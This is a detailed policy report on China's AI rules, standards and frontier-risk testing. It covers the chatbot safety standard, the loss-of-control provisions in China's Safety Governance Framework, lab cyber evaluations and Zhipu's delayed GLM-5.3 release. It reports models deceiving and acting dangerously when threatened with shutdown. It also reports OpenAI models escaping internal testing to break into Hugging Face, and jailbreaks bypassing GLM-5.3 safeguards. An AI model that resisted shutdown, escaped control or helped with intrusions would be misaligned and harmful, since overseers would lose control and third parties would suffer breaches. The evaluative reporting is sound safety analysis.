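China still had no general AI law in July 2026, when a state newspaper complained about the gap. Companies are instead bound by a series of "measures" that the CAC and other agencies have issued since 2022, each for a different use of AI. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the dates of the main ones. A company that breaks the measures on generative AI can receive a warning, an order to fix the problem or a suspension of its service.

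National standards are more detailed but have less legal force. The "T" in GB/T 45654-2025, the main standard for chatbots, marks it as recommended. But it is meant to support filing and testing, so a company that ignores it risks trouble with its application.

| Document | In force | Binding? | What companies must or should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation rules | March 2022 | Yes | Give officials details of their algorithms |
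| Deep synthesis rules | January 2023 | Yes | Control and label AI-generated media |
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Yes | Assess public services and keep banned content out of their output |
| Standard for generative AI services | November 2025 | Recommended, but supports filing | Meet numerical targets in safety tests |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Yes | Meet cybersecurity duties or pay higher fines |
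| AI ethics review measures | Issued March 2026 | Yes | Set up ethics committees and review risky work |
| Humanlike chatbot measures | July 2026 | Yes | Assess companion chatbots before launch and as they grow |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Published September 2025 | No | Guard against misuse and loss of control |

Filing began with recommendation algorithms, such as the ones that choose the next video on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Companies must explain to officials how their apps work and report changes as the technology develops. Officials look more closely at apps that they think influence public opinion, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must have a security assessment and file its algorithms. This probably applies to most chatbots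 open to the public.

In 2023, companies got a much easier rule on training data than officials first proposed. The draft would have required all training data to comply with China's information controls and reflect "core socialist values". Early Chinese models were built on open models such as Meta's Llama, which had been trained on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia that contain plenty of material China censors, so the draft could have set Chinese developers back by months. In the final version, the information controls applied only to the output of models available to the general public.

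Lobbying may have helped. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the New York Times that some influential technology companies had gotten draft policies changed. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University gave another reason, saying that China does not want strict laws to weaken companies' incentive to innovate.

The amended Cybersecurity Law is the highest-ranking of these documents but does little to regulate AI models directly. It took effect on 1 January 2026, less than three weeks before Xi's warning, and contains the law's first article on AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2025) says the article commits the state to supporting AI research and building infrastructure. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), some legislators, local governments and members of the public had asked for an article to support innovation and strengthen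 risk prevention.

So the article mostly sets out duties for the state. Companies are more likely to notice the penalties. The maximum fine is now 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), according to Lusheng Law Firm (2025). Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the amendment also extends the law's reach outside China.

### Launching a chatbot, step by step

A company launching a text chatbot in Chinese and English would work from the national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates in full. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax helped draft the standard they are tested against.

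**Choosing the data.** The company first takes a random sample from each website, dataset or supplier it wants to use. If more than 5 per cent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not collect from that source. It samples the data again after collection, with the same limit. These checks bring back a weaker version of the requirement that officials dropped in 2023. Foreign data is allowed if the company combines it "reasonably" with Chinese data, but the standard sets no ratio.

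The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of "core socialist values", from inciting people to overthrow the system to pornography and harmful falsehoods
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy
- two kinds of poor answer, inaccurate and unhelpful, that matter in sensitive services such as medicine

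The first 29 define illegal and unhealthy training data.

**Cleaning the data.** The company then has to filter all the data it has collected. Afterwards, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 per cent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98 per cent. If the data includes personal information, the company generally needs the consent of the people concerned, and separate consent for sensitive details such as medical records. Getting consent would be very hard for text copied from millions of web pages. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts whether the stricter requirements are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

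Next, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them about core socialist values and discrimination. People judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and software judges the answers to another random draw of at least 1,000. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

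This test applies to the model's raw output, and the company can add filters before users see anything. That may explain why a government so concerned about content would let a chatbot pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000.

The company also needs two sets of at least 500 test questions each, one that the chatbot should refuse and one that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

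| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% safe |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% safe |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

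The 5 per cent limit on sources and the 90 per cent pass mark for answers are in the main text of the standard. The other pass marks come from an appendix of reference methods, so the company may find those easier to dispute.

**Filing and running the service.** The company can then apply for its security assessment and file its algorithms. After launch, it should:

- watch what users type for attempts to steal data or trick the model
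- suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal material
- update its list of banned keywords, which must have at least 10,000 entries, every week
- update its test questions every month
- give users an easy way to stop it from training on their conversations, for example within four clicks
- have enough staff to monitor a service of its size
- assess the chatbot again after an important update
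- have emergency measures ready in case something goes wrong with the model

None of the 31 risks is about designing weapons, breaking into computers or resisting human control. Some questions about bombs or hacking would presumably come under terrorism or national security. But a company could meet every target in the table without finding out how much its model could help someone make a virus, or how the model would behave as an agent with access to a corporate network.

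### What compliance means for Zhipu

Zhipu (Z.ai) was one of the first big Chinese model developers to describe these duties to investors, when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It warned that complying with half a dozen or more sets of AI rules was a substantial burden, according to The Star. The company has to screen out information that the government considers illegal, and it could not promise that it would always satisfy regulators. Falling short, it said, "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences".

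Companies about to list have a legal interest in mentioning anything that might go wrong, so the warning doesn't prove that regulation was holding Zhipu back. Its accounts show that the cost of computing was a more obvious constraint. In 2024 it spent 1.55 billion yuan on computing services, about five times its revenue and 71 per cent of its research budget.

Still, Zhipu's account of its work in 2025 shows how much compliance affects the model itself. Zhipu screened output against more than 500,000 sensitive terms, fifty times the minimum in the standard. It gave mainstream media more weight in its training data to promote "positive values", and wrote its rules for labelling data to fit core socialist values. A "blue team" attacked the model to find weaknesses. The company had a three-level emergency plan for security incidents and ran regular drills.

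Much of this would be useful against other dangers. A team that tries to make a chatbot insult the Party could also try to make it explain how to build a weapon. Zhipu says its filters are meant to stop people from using its models for cyberattacks. It told investors that badly handled AI could be catastrophic, and it has signed voluntary commitments on frontier risk. But the duties it described as a legal burden were about content, data and algorithms.

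### Chatbots that act like people

The rules on humanlike chatbots regulate more than content. Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the December 2025 draft a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance because it dealt with addiction and psychological harm. The draft covered AI that imitates human thought and communication and engages in "emotional interaction" with people. Carnegie's analysts were unsure whether that included only companion apps or nearly every chatbot.

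The draft would have required companies to train the chatbots only on government-approved information, according to The Star, and to build emotional profiles of users so that they could step in if someone seemed likely to harm themselves. These profiles raise a privacy concern, since a company can't monitor users for signs of despair without collecting very intimate data.

The final measures, which five agencies issued on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. A provider must assess the safety of a humanlike service before launch and send a report to the provincial office of the CAC. It must do so again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers are liable if they don't comply.

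The user thresholds are a simple way to match the rules to the size of the risk. They work well for a harm like dependence, which becomes a bigger social problem as more people use the product. They would be a poor guide to the risk of loss of control, because a model that can copy itself or break into other computers could be dangerous before it has any users.

Rules issued on 20 March apply earlier in development. Organisations whose AI work may raise ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review that work (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Some high-risk projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need a review by outside experts. These measures could catch a dangerous project before it becomes a public service, but the examples again concern harm to users rather than systems that escape their developers' control.

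### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Guidance from the CAC's standards bodies discussed AI escaping human control well before January 2026. TC260 released the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. It wrote the document to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The framework described uncontrollable AI as a future danger, in which a system might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans.

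Version 2.0 of the framework, released in September 2025, added a principle of trustworthy use and preventing loss of control (防范失控). Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the main aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. China Daily (2025) reports that he called this a "major leap" and thought the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

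So 失控 was already an official term for an AI risk four months before the January warning. That makes it a little more likely that Xi, or the Xinhua reporters, had AI systems in mind, but it doesn't settle the meaning, because the framework uses the idea of losing control in two ways.

In one sense, familiar to AI safety researchers, people lose control of an advanced system. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework's approach as building human control into the critical stages of a system so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations", the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" to stop the system immediately. Such a switch is only useful if the operators notice the problem in time and still control the computers the model is running on.

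Sheehan and Singer report that the framework also warns of a second kind of loss of control, in which terrorists could use AI to learn about missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This could happen even when the model does exactly what its user asks. Developers are supposed to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data. That is more practical than a kill switch, though a capable model might work out some of the missing information from ordinary science.

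Sheehan and Singer found other changes from version 1.0. The new framework warns that flaws in an open-source model can spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals could use such models to train "malicious" ones. It proposes a stronger assessment of how flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. The framework also predicts a significant fall in demand for traditional labour, while version 1.0 only vaguely mentioned changing attitudes to employment.

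The framework isn't binding. It covers nearly thirty risks but doesn't show which ones the leadership would make sacrifices to prevent. Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is Chinese. The CAC had it released during the country's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later, and the first version had already led to new Chinese standards. Alibaba and Huawei were among the companies that contributed. The framework could also be meant partly for foreigners, since TC260 published an official English translation with each version.

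Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 of the framework had brought existential risks into policy. The text does cover these risks, but whether they become part of policy depends on what regulators do next with the framework.

### Emergency plans and new standards

In early 2025, Concordia AI found references to AI safety in high-level emergency plans. The plans contain instructions for officials to prepare, but they don't include what a company must do in the first hour after one of its models breaks into another company's servers.

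For companies, the closest equivalent is a short passage in the chatbot standard, under which they should have emergency measures for their models, deal promptly with safety problems and then improve the model, for example by retraining it. An assessor checks that the plan and the records exist. This is sensible preparation for a chatbot that starts producing banned content, but retraining is too slow to stop an agent that is already attacking something.

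More detailed rules may come from TC260, which has tried to turn its frameworks into standards quickly. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Under the framework, the grade would depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely. Because intelligence counts separately, a very capable model could get a high grade even if few people use it.

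The committee's AI safety group met again in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May 2026. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended and discussed 16 proposed national standards. Proposals can take a long time to become standards and may change a great deal in the process.

The chatbot standard gives some idea of how long it might take to turn the parts of Framework 2.0 on loss of control into a standard. TC260 published the technical document behind the chatbot standard in February 2024 and a draft standard that May. The government issued the final version in April 2025, and it took effect that November, 21 months after the first document. At the same speed, a standard on loss of control would take effect around June 2027. It could easily take longer, because companies know how to check a chatbot's answers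 for banned content, such as insults to martyrs, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI system will obey its operators in a situation they did not foresee.

### The comparison with California

Scott Singer said OpenAI and Alibaba face "quite different" legal requirements for testing before release, contrasting California's frontier AI law with China's rules on information and data. California requires companies to plan for loss of control and for the possibility that AI could cause a large number of deaths.

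China is stricter than California on the subjects it chooses to regulate. It sets sample sizes and pass marks and requires a filing, while the duty Singer described in California is to plan. A Chinese regulator can hold up a chatbot for giving the wrong answers about history. California's law covers fewer dangers, but they are the ones that could kill many people.

The rules also differ in when they begin to apply. China's generative AI measures and the chatbot standard cover services for the public. OpenAI's models were in an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face in July, and one of them was unreleased. A Chinese company could run a similar test on a model that had never gone through the 2,000 questions. China's cybersecurity laws would still forbid the break-in, but nothing in the chatbot standard would help prevent it.

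One reply to Singer is that Chinese rules are moving towards frontier risk, as he has partly argued himself. In their article on Framework 2.0, Sheehan and Singer saw the passages on weapons and human control as an attempt to address large-scale dangers early. They expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States would. But they also noted that control of political content had driven China's binding rules so far, that this was unlikely to change, and that China was behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

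In the summer of 2026, the reply was still mostly a forecast. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina in July that China concentrated on the safety of applications and placed only modest requirements on foundation models, the general models that companies build products on. Singer's comparison therefore still held half a year after he made it, although China's guidance was closer to Californian law than its binding rules were.

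### What changed after the January warning?

In the six months after Xi's 20 January speech, Chinese regulators issued at least two new sets of binding AI rules, one on ethics reviews and one on humanlike chatbots. No known document links either set to the January warning, and the timing suggests that regulators would have issued both anyway.

The CAC published its draft chatbot measures in December, and the public consultation closed on 25 January, according to Digital Policy Alert. Xinhua had released the feature containing Xi's warning one day earlier, so officials could have made the final text stricter in response. However, the final wording suggests continuity with earlier rules. MLex's *China issues rules for companionship AI with tiered oversight* describes the approach as "prudent and inclusive", with different levels of supervision. The 2023 measures on generative AI used almost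 the same wording.

The ethics measures came out two months after the speech. Several agencies issued them together, and agreeing on a joint text usually takes longer than that, so the work had probably begun in 2025. At most, Xi's warning may have encouraged officials to finish it. The amended Cybersecurity Law was complete before he spoke.

AI agents were a main theme of the Shanghai conference in July, and the CAC published an initiative on governing them at the same time. The initiative was about global governance, with a section on "respecting diverse governance models", as Johanna Costigan noted in DigiChina, and did not create duties for Chinese companies. Samm Sacks pointed out that agents also strain existing rules on personal data, under which companies should have people's consent, use the data only for a stated purpose and collect no more than they need. An agent that reads someone's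 email to book a trip will see much that has nothing to do with travel. The export controls proposed in October would restrict some agents, but only when companies send the technology abroad.

A general AI law could bring these requirements together. New AI legislation is on the State Council's agenda for 2026, according to compliancehub.wiki (2026), a compliance website. But this may mean several narrow laws rather than one broad one, and Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) reported that China was turning towards rules for particular sectors. In Shanghai, Xi listed laws and regulations among the ways to manage AI risk. Supporters of a general law can cite this, although he did not say that China needed one.

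## What are Chinese laboratories and researchers doing about frontier risk?

State-backed institutes in China test AI models for dangers that binding rules don't cover, such as cyberattacks, deception and models copying themselves onto other computers. The companies that build the models publish much less on these subjects. In August 2026 Zhipu (Z.ai) held back a model for two weeks because it was so good at hacking. An American competitor later found the model's safeguards easy to bypass.

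### A network instead of a testing institute

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier models. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025 but does not test models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing organisations that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) means roughly "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". "Network" describes the structure better than "association", and the Chinese name puts development before safety.

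CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which supplied the Politburo's lecturer on 30 January. A less obvious member is CCID, an industrial research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that had done little on AI policy. Singer and colleagues guess that it either provides administrative support or represents industry. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

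The government already listened to the association's leading figures. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan advises the State Council. They say the government supports the association. Singer and colleagues believe them, but could not establish what the association's relationship with the government is.

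With a network, the Party doesn't have to put one institution in charge of AI safety, but nobody is clearly responsible for examining a powerful model before its release. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, who attended the Shanghai conference in July 2026, thinks a division of labour is forming anyway. He writes in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that Shanghai is building the technical equipment for testing models while groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for. One of the Beijing groups, led by Zeng Yi, has a set of tests called ForesightSafety Bench that extends to catastrophic and existential risks.

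Triolo considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable tester in the country, partly because it trains its own large models and knows how they work. This also gives it a conflict of interest, since it would be judging its competitors. He found little public evidence that it can demand early access to anyone's model, or that a bad result would stop a release.

### What the companies promised

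In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and do research on frontier safety. The commitments are not legally binding and set no level of danger at which a company must stop.

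Zhipu had already gone further by signing an international pledge at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Companies that signed were to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, saying which risks they would regard as intolerable and what they would do if they could not reduce them. Seventeen months after that deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Zhipu still had no published framework. It found none from Alibaba or DeepSeek either.

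### Red lines and yellow lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the fullest Chinese framework for frontier risk in 2025. It gives more detail than the companies' commitments about when to stop. Assessors judge a risk by where people will use the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. A model that is good at finding software flaws is a bigger worry if it has internet access and anyone can use it.

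The laboratory's first test report, Chen, Chen and colleagues' *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), sets two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. They divide models into three zones:

- In the green zone, a developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, it should strengthen the safeguards and control who gets access.
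- In the red zone, it should suspend development, release or both.

These are recommendations, so a company that ignored a red line would break no rule. They are still more definite than TC260's framework about what a test result should lead to.

The 2025 report covered seven areas of risk, and no model crossed a red line in any of them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated five of the seven in a version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* dated 15 February.

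| Risk | Result in July 2025 | New finding in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No model over the yellow line | Best model scored 0.335 out of 1 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most models possibly in the yellow zone | Not updated |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer reasoning models were markedly more persuasive |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | Bad examples in 1–5% of the training data made models dishonest on other subjects |
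| Uncontrolled AI research | No model over the yellow line | Agents picked up unsafe habits, and reminders about safety did little to stop them |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, some reasoning models yellow | Some models behaved dangerously when threatened with shutdown |

The seventh area, AI agents working together to commit fraud, also had no update. New results would have been most useful in biology, where the laboratory could not rule out in 2025 that most models already needed extra safeguards.

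The deception and self-replication tests concern loss of control in the narrow sense that AI researchers use. They took place in artificial settings, some of which researchers had designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they are better evidence that models can behave this way than of how often they do so in ordinary use. A leading state-backed laboratory was measuring these risks six months before Xi's January warning, so Chinese officials could have consulted it about what AI loss of control might look like.

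### How the cyber tests worked

Liu and colleagues tested thirteen models for the February report. Eight were Chinese, but none came from DeepSeek. Ten have published scores for autonomous cyberattack. Each model controlled a hacking agent that had five attempts to break into each of 32 simulated targets. An attempt succeeded if the agent retrieved a hidden piece of text.

Seventeen of the targets were single machines with one known flaw. Seven were small networks, most of which also contained harmless machines that could waste the agent's time. In five more, the agent had to break into one machine to reach the next, and the last three were behind commercial-grade firewalls. Targets in the harder groups counted for more in the final score.

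Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, came first with 0.335, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 0.280. Alibaba's Qwen3-max was the best Chinese model at 0.190, followed by ByteDance's Doubao at 0.170 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 at 0.166. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 0.063. Claude solved 59 per cent of the single-machine targets but 13 per cent of the chains, and no model finished the longest chain.

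The report contradicts itself on whether AI can get past a working firewall. The text says that no model got past any of the three, but the results table shows Claude, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1 with a third of the marks, which means they got past one. The final scores only add up if the table is right, so the text is probably left over from an earlier draft. The report also names a ByteDance model as the worst performer, although two others scored lower.

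The results were also soon out of date. The laboratory stopped testing on 31 January, and by July a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, had completed a simulated attack on a whole corporate network.

### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Zhipu and Alibaba got D-minus and DeepSeek got an F. All three failed on risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities and letting outsiders check the results. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C-plus, and two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, also failed.

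Zhipu was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, and the reviewers found it more open than the other two. Alibaba disclosed more about its models' tendency to misbehave, and has one safety team for the Qwen models and another for the company. DeepSeek received the lowest grade of the three for sharing information. Moonshot was not among the nine companies graded.

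The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. They described leaving extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity". That fits the earlier evidence on compliance, because the government's mandatory tests don't cover those risks.

The index measures what companies publish, so a company that tests carefully and says nothing looks the same as one that doesn't test. Some of its 37 indicators, such as signing the EU's code of practice or reporting to the G7, also suit Western companies better. The institute tried to correct for this by briefing the graders on Chinese law, and one of the seven graders was Zeng Yi. But the missing frameworks are hard to explain as a cultural difference, because Zhipu had promised to write one.

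### Zhipu delays a model

Zhipu's disclosures improved over the summer. It released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June without publishing any results on cyber skills or safeguards, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 14 August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 with scores on hacking tests, and said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks to finish security checks and strengthen the safeguards.

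Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of open weights. The model card, which describes the model to its users, said the model's cyber abilities had developed faster than expected, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The table gives Zhipu's figures beside those for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use.

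| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack tasks completed in two hours (ExploitGym) | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| Attack tasks completed in six hours (ExploitGym) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws and was well behind at exploiting them, but it had more than doubled its predecessor's exploitation score in two months. Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, and would limit the most sensitive functions to verified users.

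Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, seven weeks before the draft export controls. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the screening and retrain it not to refuse requests. Zhipu conceded that it could not control such changes, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The licence requires a safety review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This requirement is unlikely to stop criminal gangs, which would probably fall below the revenue threshold and ignore the licence anyway.

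The delay gave Zhipu time to test the model and its launch partners a short head start on fixing their software. It did little to limit what an attacker could do in September. Zhipu responds that small security teams and volunteer programmers need strong tools too, and it offered to audit open-source projects. In July, Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's escaped models after an American model refused to help.

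### How outsiders tested Chinese models

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and judged the model's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions, even when the testers used known tricks to get around its refusals. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks step by step without stating any bad intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese models.

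Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code on the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

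The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the best American models 28.5. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences, so a real company would be harder to break into. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

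GLM-5.3 then drew the strongest criticism. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Anthropic's own protected models. They also cited a CAISI report of 17 September that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

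### Can the foreign tests be trusted?

All of these assessors have an interest in the result. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls on chips for China. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek followed from President Trump's AI Action Plan and compared models on cost and adoption as well as security. Washington policy circles often discuss Chinese AI mainly as a threat, as does the first chapter of *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the think tank CNAS.

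The test design can also favour American models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights, without any filters Zhipu may add to its own service, and compared its refusals with those of American models running with their companies' filters on. CAISI acknowledged that testing through Zhipu's service might have given different results. The comparison is unfair to Zhipu as a company, but it is the right way to judge what an attacker could do, since an attacker can also download the weights.

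Outside tests of GLM-5.2's hacking ability came close to Zhipu's own result. Zhipu reports a score of 24.4 per cent on ExploitBench, while the joint British and American test found 24 per cent and CAISI's own test found 21.4. A hostile tester trying to exaggerate the danger would have reported a higher score than the developer did. CAISI also found that none of the publicly known methods of hijacking AI agents worked on GLM-5.2.

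The claims about weak safeguards have less independent support. The most striking percentages for GLM-5.3 come from a competitor, and they would be more convincing if a Chinese institute had repeated the test. It is still plausible that the model's safeguards are weak, because CAISI found the same weakness in GLM-5.2, and the British and American testers found it in Kimi K3.

On 17 August Greg Brockman, president of the competing lab OpenAI, said that open models with cyber skills like GLM-5.3's would probably speed up the growth of cyber threats. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, and that Kimi K3's results suggested the alarm about open models might be excessive. Those results were less reassuring about GLM-5.3, which scored far higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench.

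A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, makes the opposite complaint, that foreigners have examined Chinese models too little. Until 2026, UK AISI had published results only on American systems. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but then left the results unpublished. The official also says that Chinese developers neither test rigorously nor publish much documentation. That is a fair description of GLM-5.2's release in June, but it has been too broad since August.

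### How worried are Chinese experts?

Zeng Yi, who is among the most worried, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term, because people had not found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses. He and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, signed a one-sentence statement that year ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yao, Xue and Zhang have also signed international appeals for red lines.

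These scientists were still working with foreign colleagues in 2026. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Yao, Xue, Zhang, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI on the steering committee of an international safety research agenda. Members took part as individuals, so their participation doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

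Zhou treats safety more as an engineering problem. His laboratory follows what it calls the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. This implies that a laboratory whose safety work has fallen behind should slow down, which Xi has never said. Someone who fears extinction could still object that equal progress is not reassuring if safety starts far behind.

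Others think the larger danger lies in holding AI back. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, argued in 2023 that failing to develop AI was the greatest insecurity. His company has since advertised a system for finding software flaws as a match for Mythos. The Party writer Yang Jianlei also dismisses fears of rogue AI. The article on AI legislation in Twenty-First Century is more moderate and describes loss of control as a distant worry.

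Many people in the companies seem closer to the sceptics. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who spoke to developers around the Shanghai conference, found that they generally treated safety as compliance with rules they already found burdensome. They thought of artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work", which sounds more like a product than a new species. They gave little priority to loss of control, though some safety institutes were paying it more attention.

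Several developers blamed Washington, telling Graylin that a shortage of chips encourages laboratories to cut corners on testing. They are probably partly right, given how much of Zhipu's budget goes on computing. But companies that want the chips have an interest in making this argument, and Zhipu managed two extra weeks of evaluation when it decided that GLM-5.3 needed them.

Triolo left the same conference much more hopeful, and wrote that Chinese thinking on safety had evolved a great deal in a year. They may differ mostly because he spent more of his time on the institutes and Graylin spent more on the companies. Graylin and colleagues also report that regulators still understand safety mainly as security and control of information, so regulators have not yet adopted the institutes' concerns.

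The worried scientists have access to the leadership. Singer and colleagues thought Xi's April 2025 speech to the Politburo might already show the scientists' influence. Zhou Bowen briefed the State Council in February, four days before the date on his laboratory's new test report, though Xinhua's English account of the meeting contained no warning.

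## What does Beijing ask of other countries on frontier AI risk?

Beijing asks other governments to keep AI under human control, to make the rules for it at the United Nations, and to share the technology with poorer countries. Its main proposals set no level of danger at which a developer would have to stop, and they give foreigners no way to check Chinese models. China has made its most specific commitments to the United States. The two governments have agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that each should be able to alert the other to AI incidents.

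### What China has proposed and signed

Xi put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for partners in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips the day before. In the Initiative, China calls for AI to stay under human control and for tests based on each AI system's level of risk. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and wants developing countries to have more say. China did not explain how people might lose control of AI, who would run the tests or what should happen to a system that failed.

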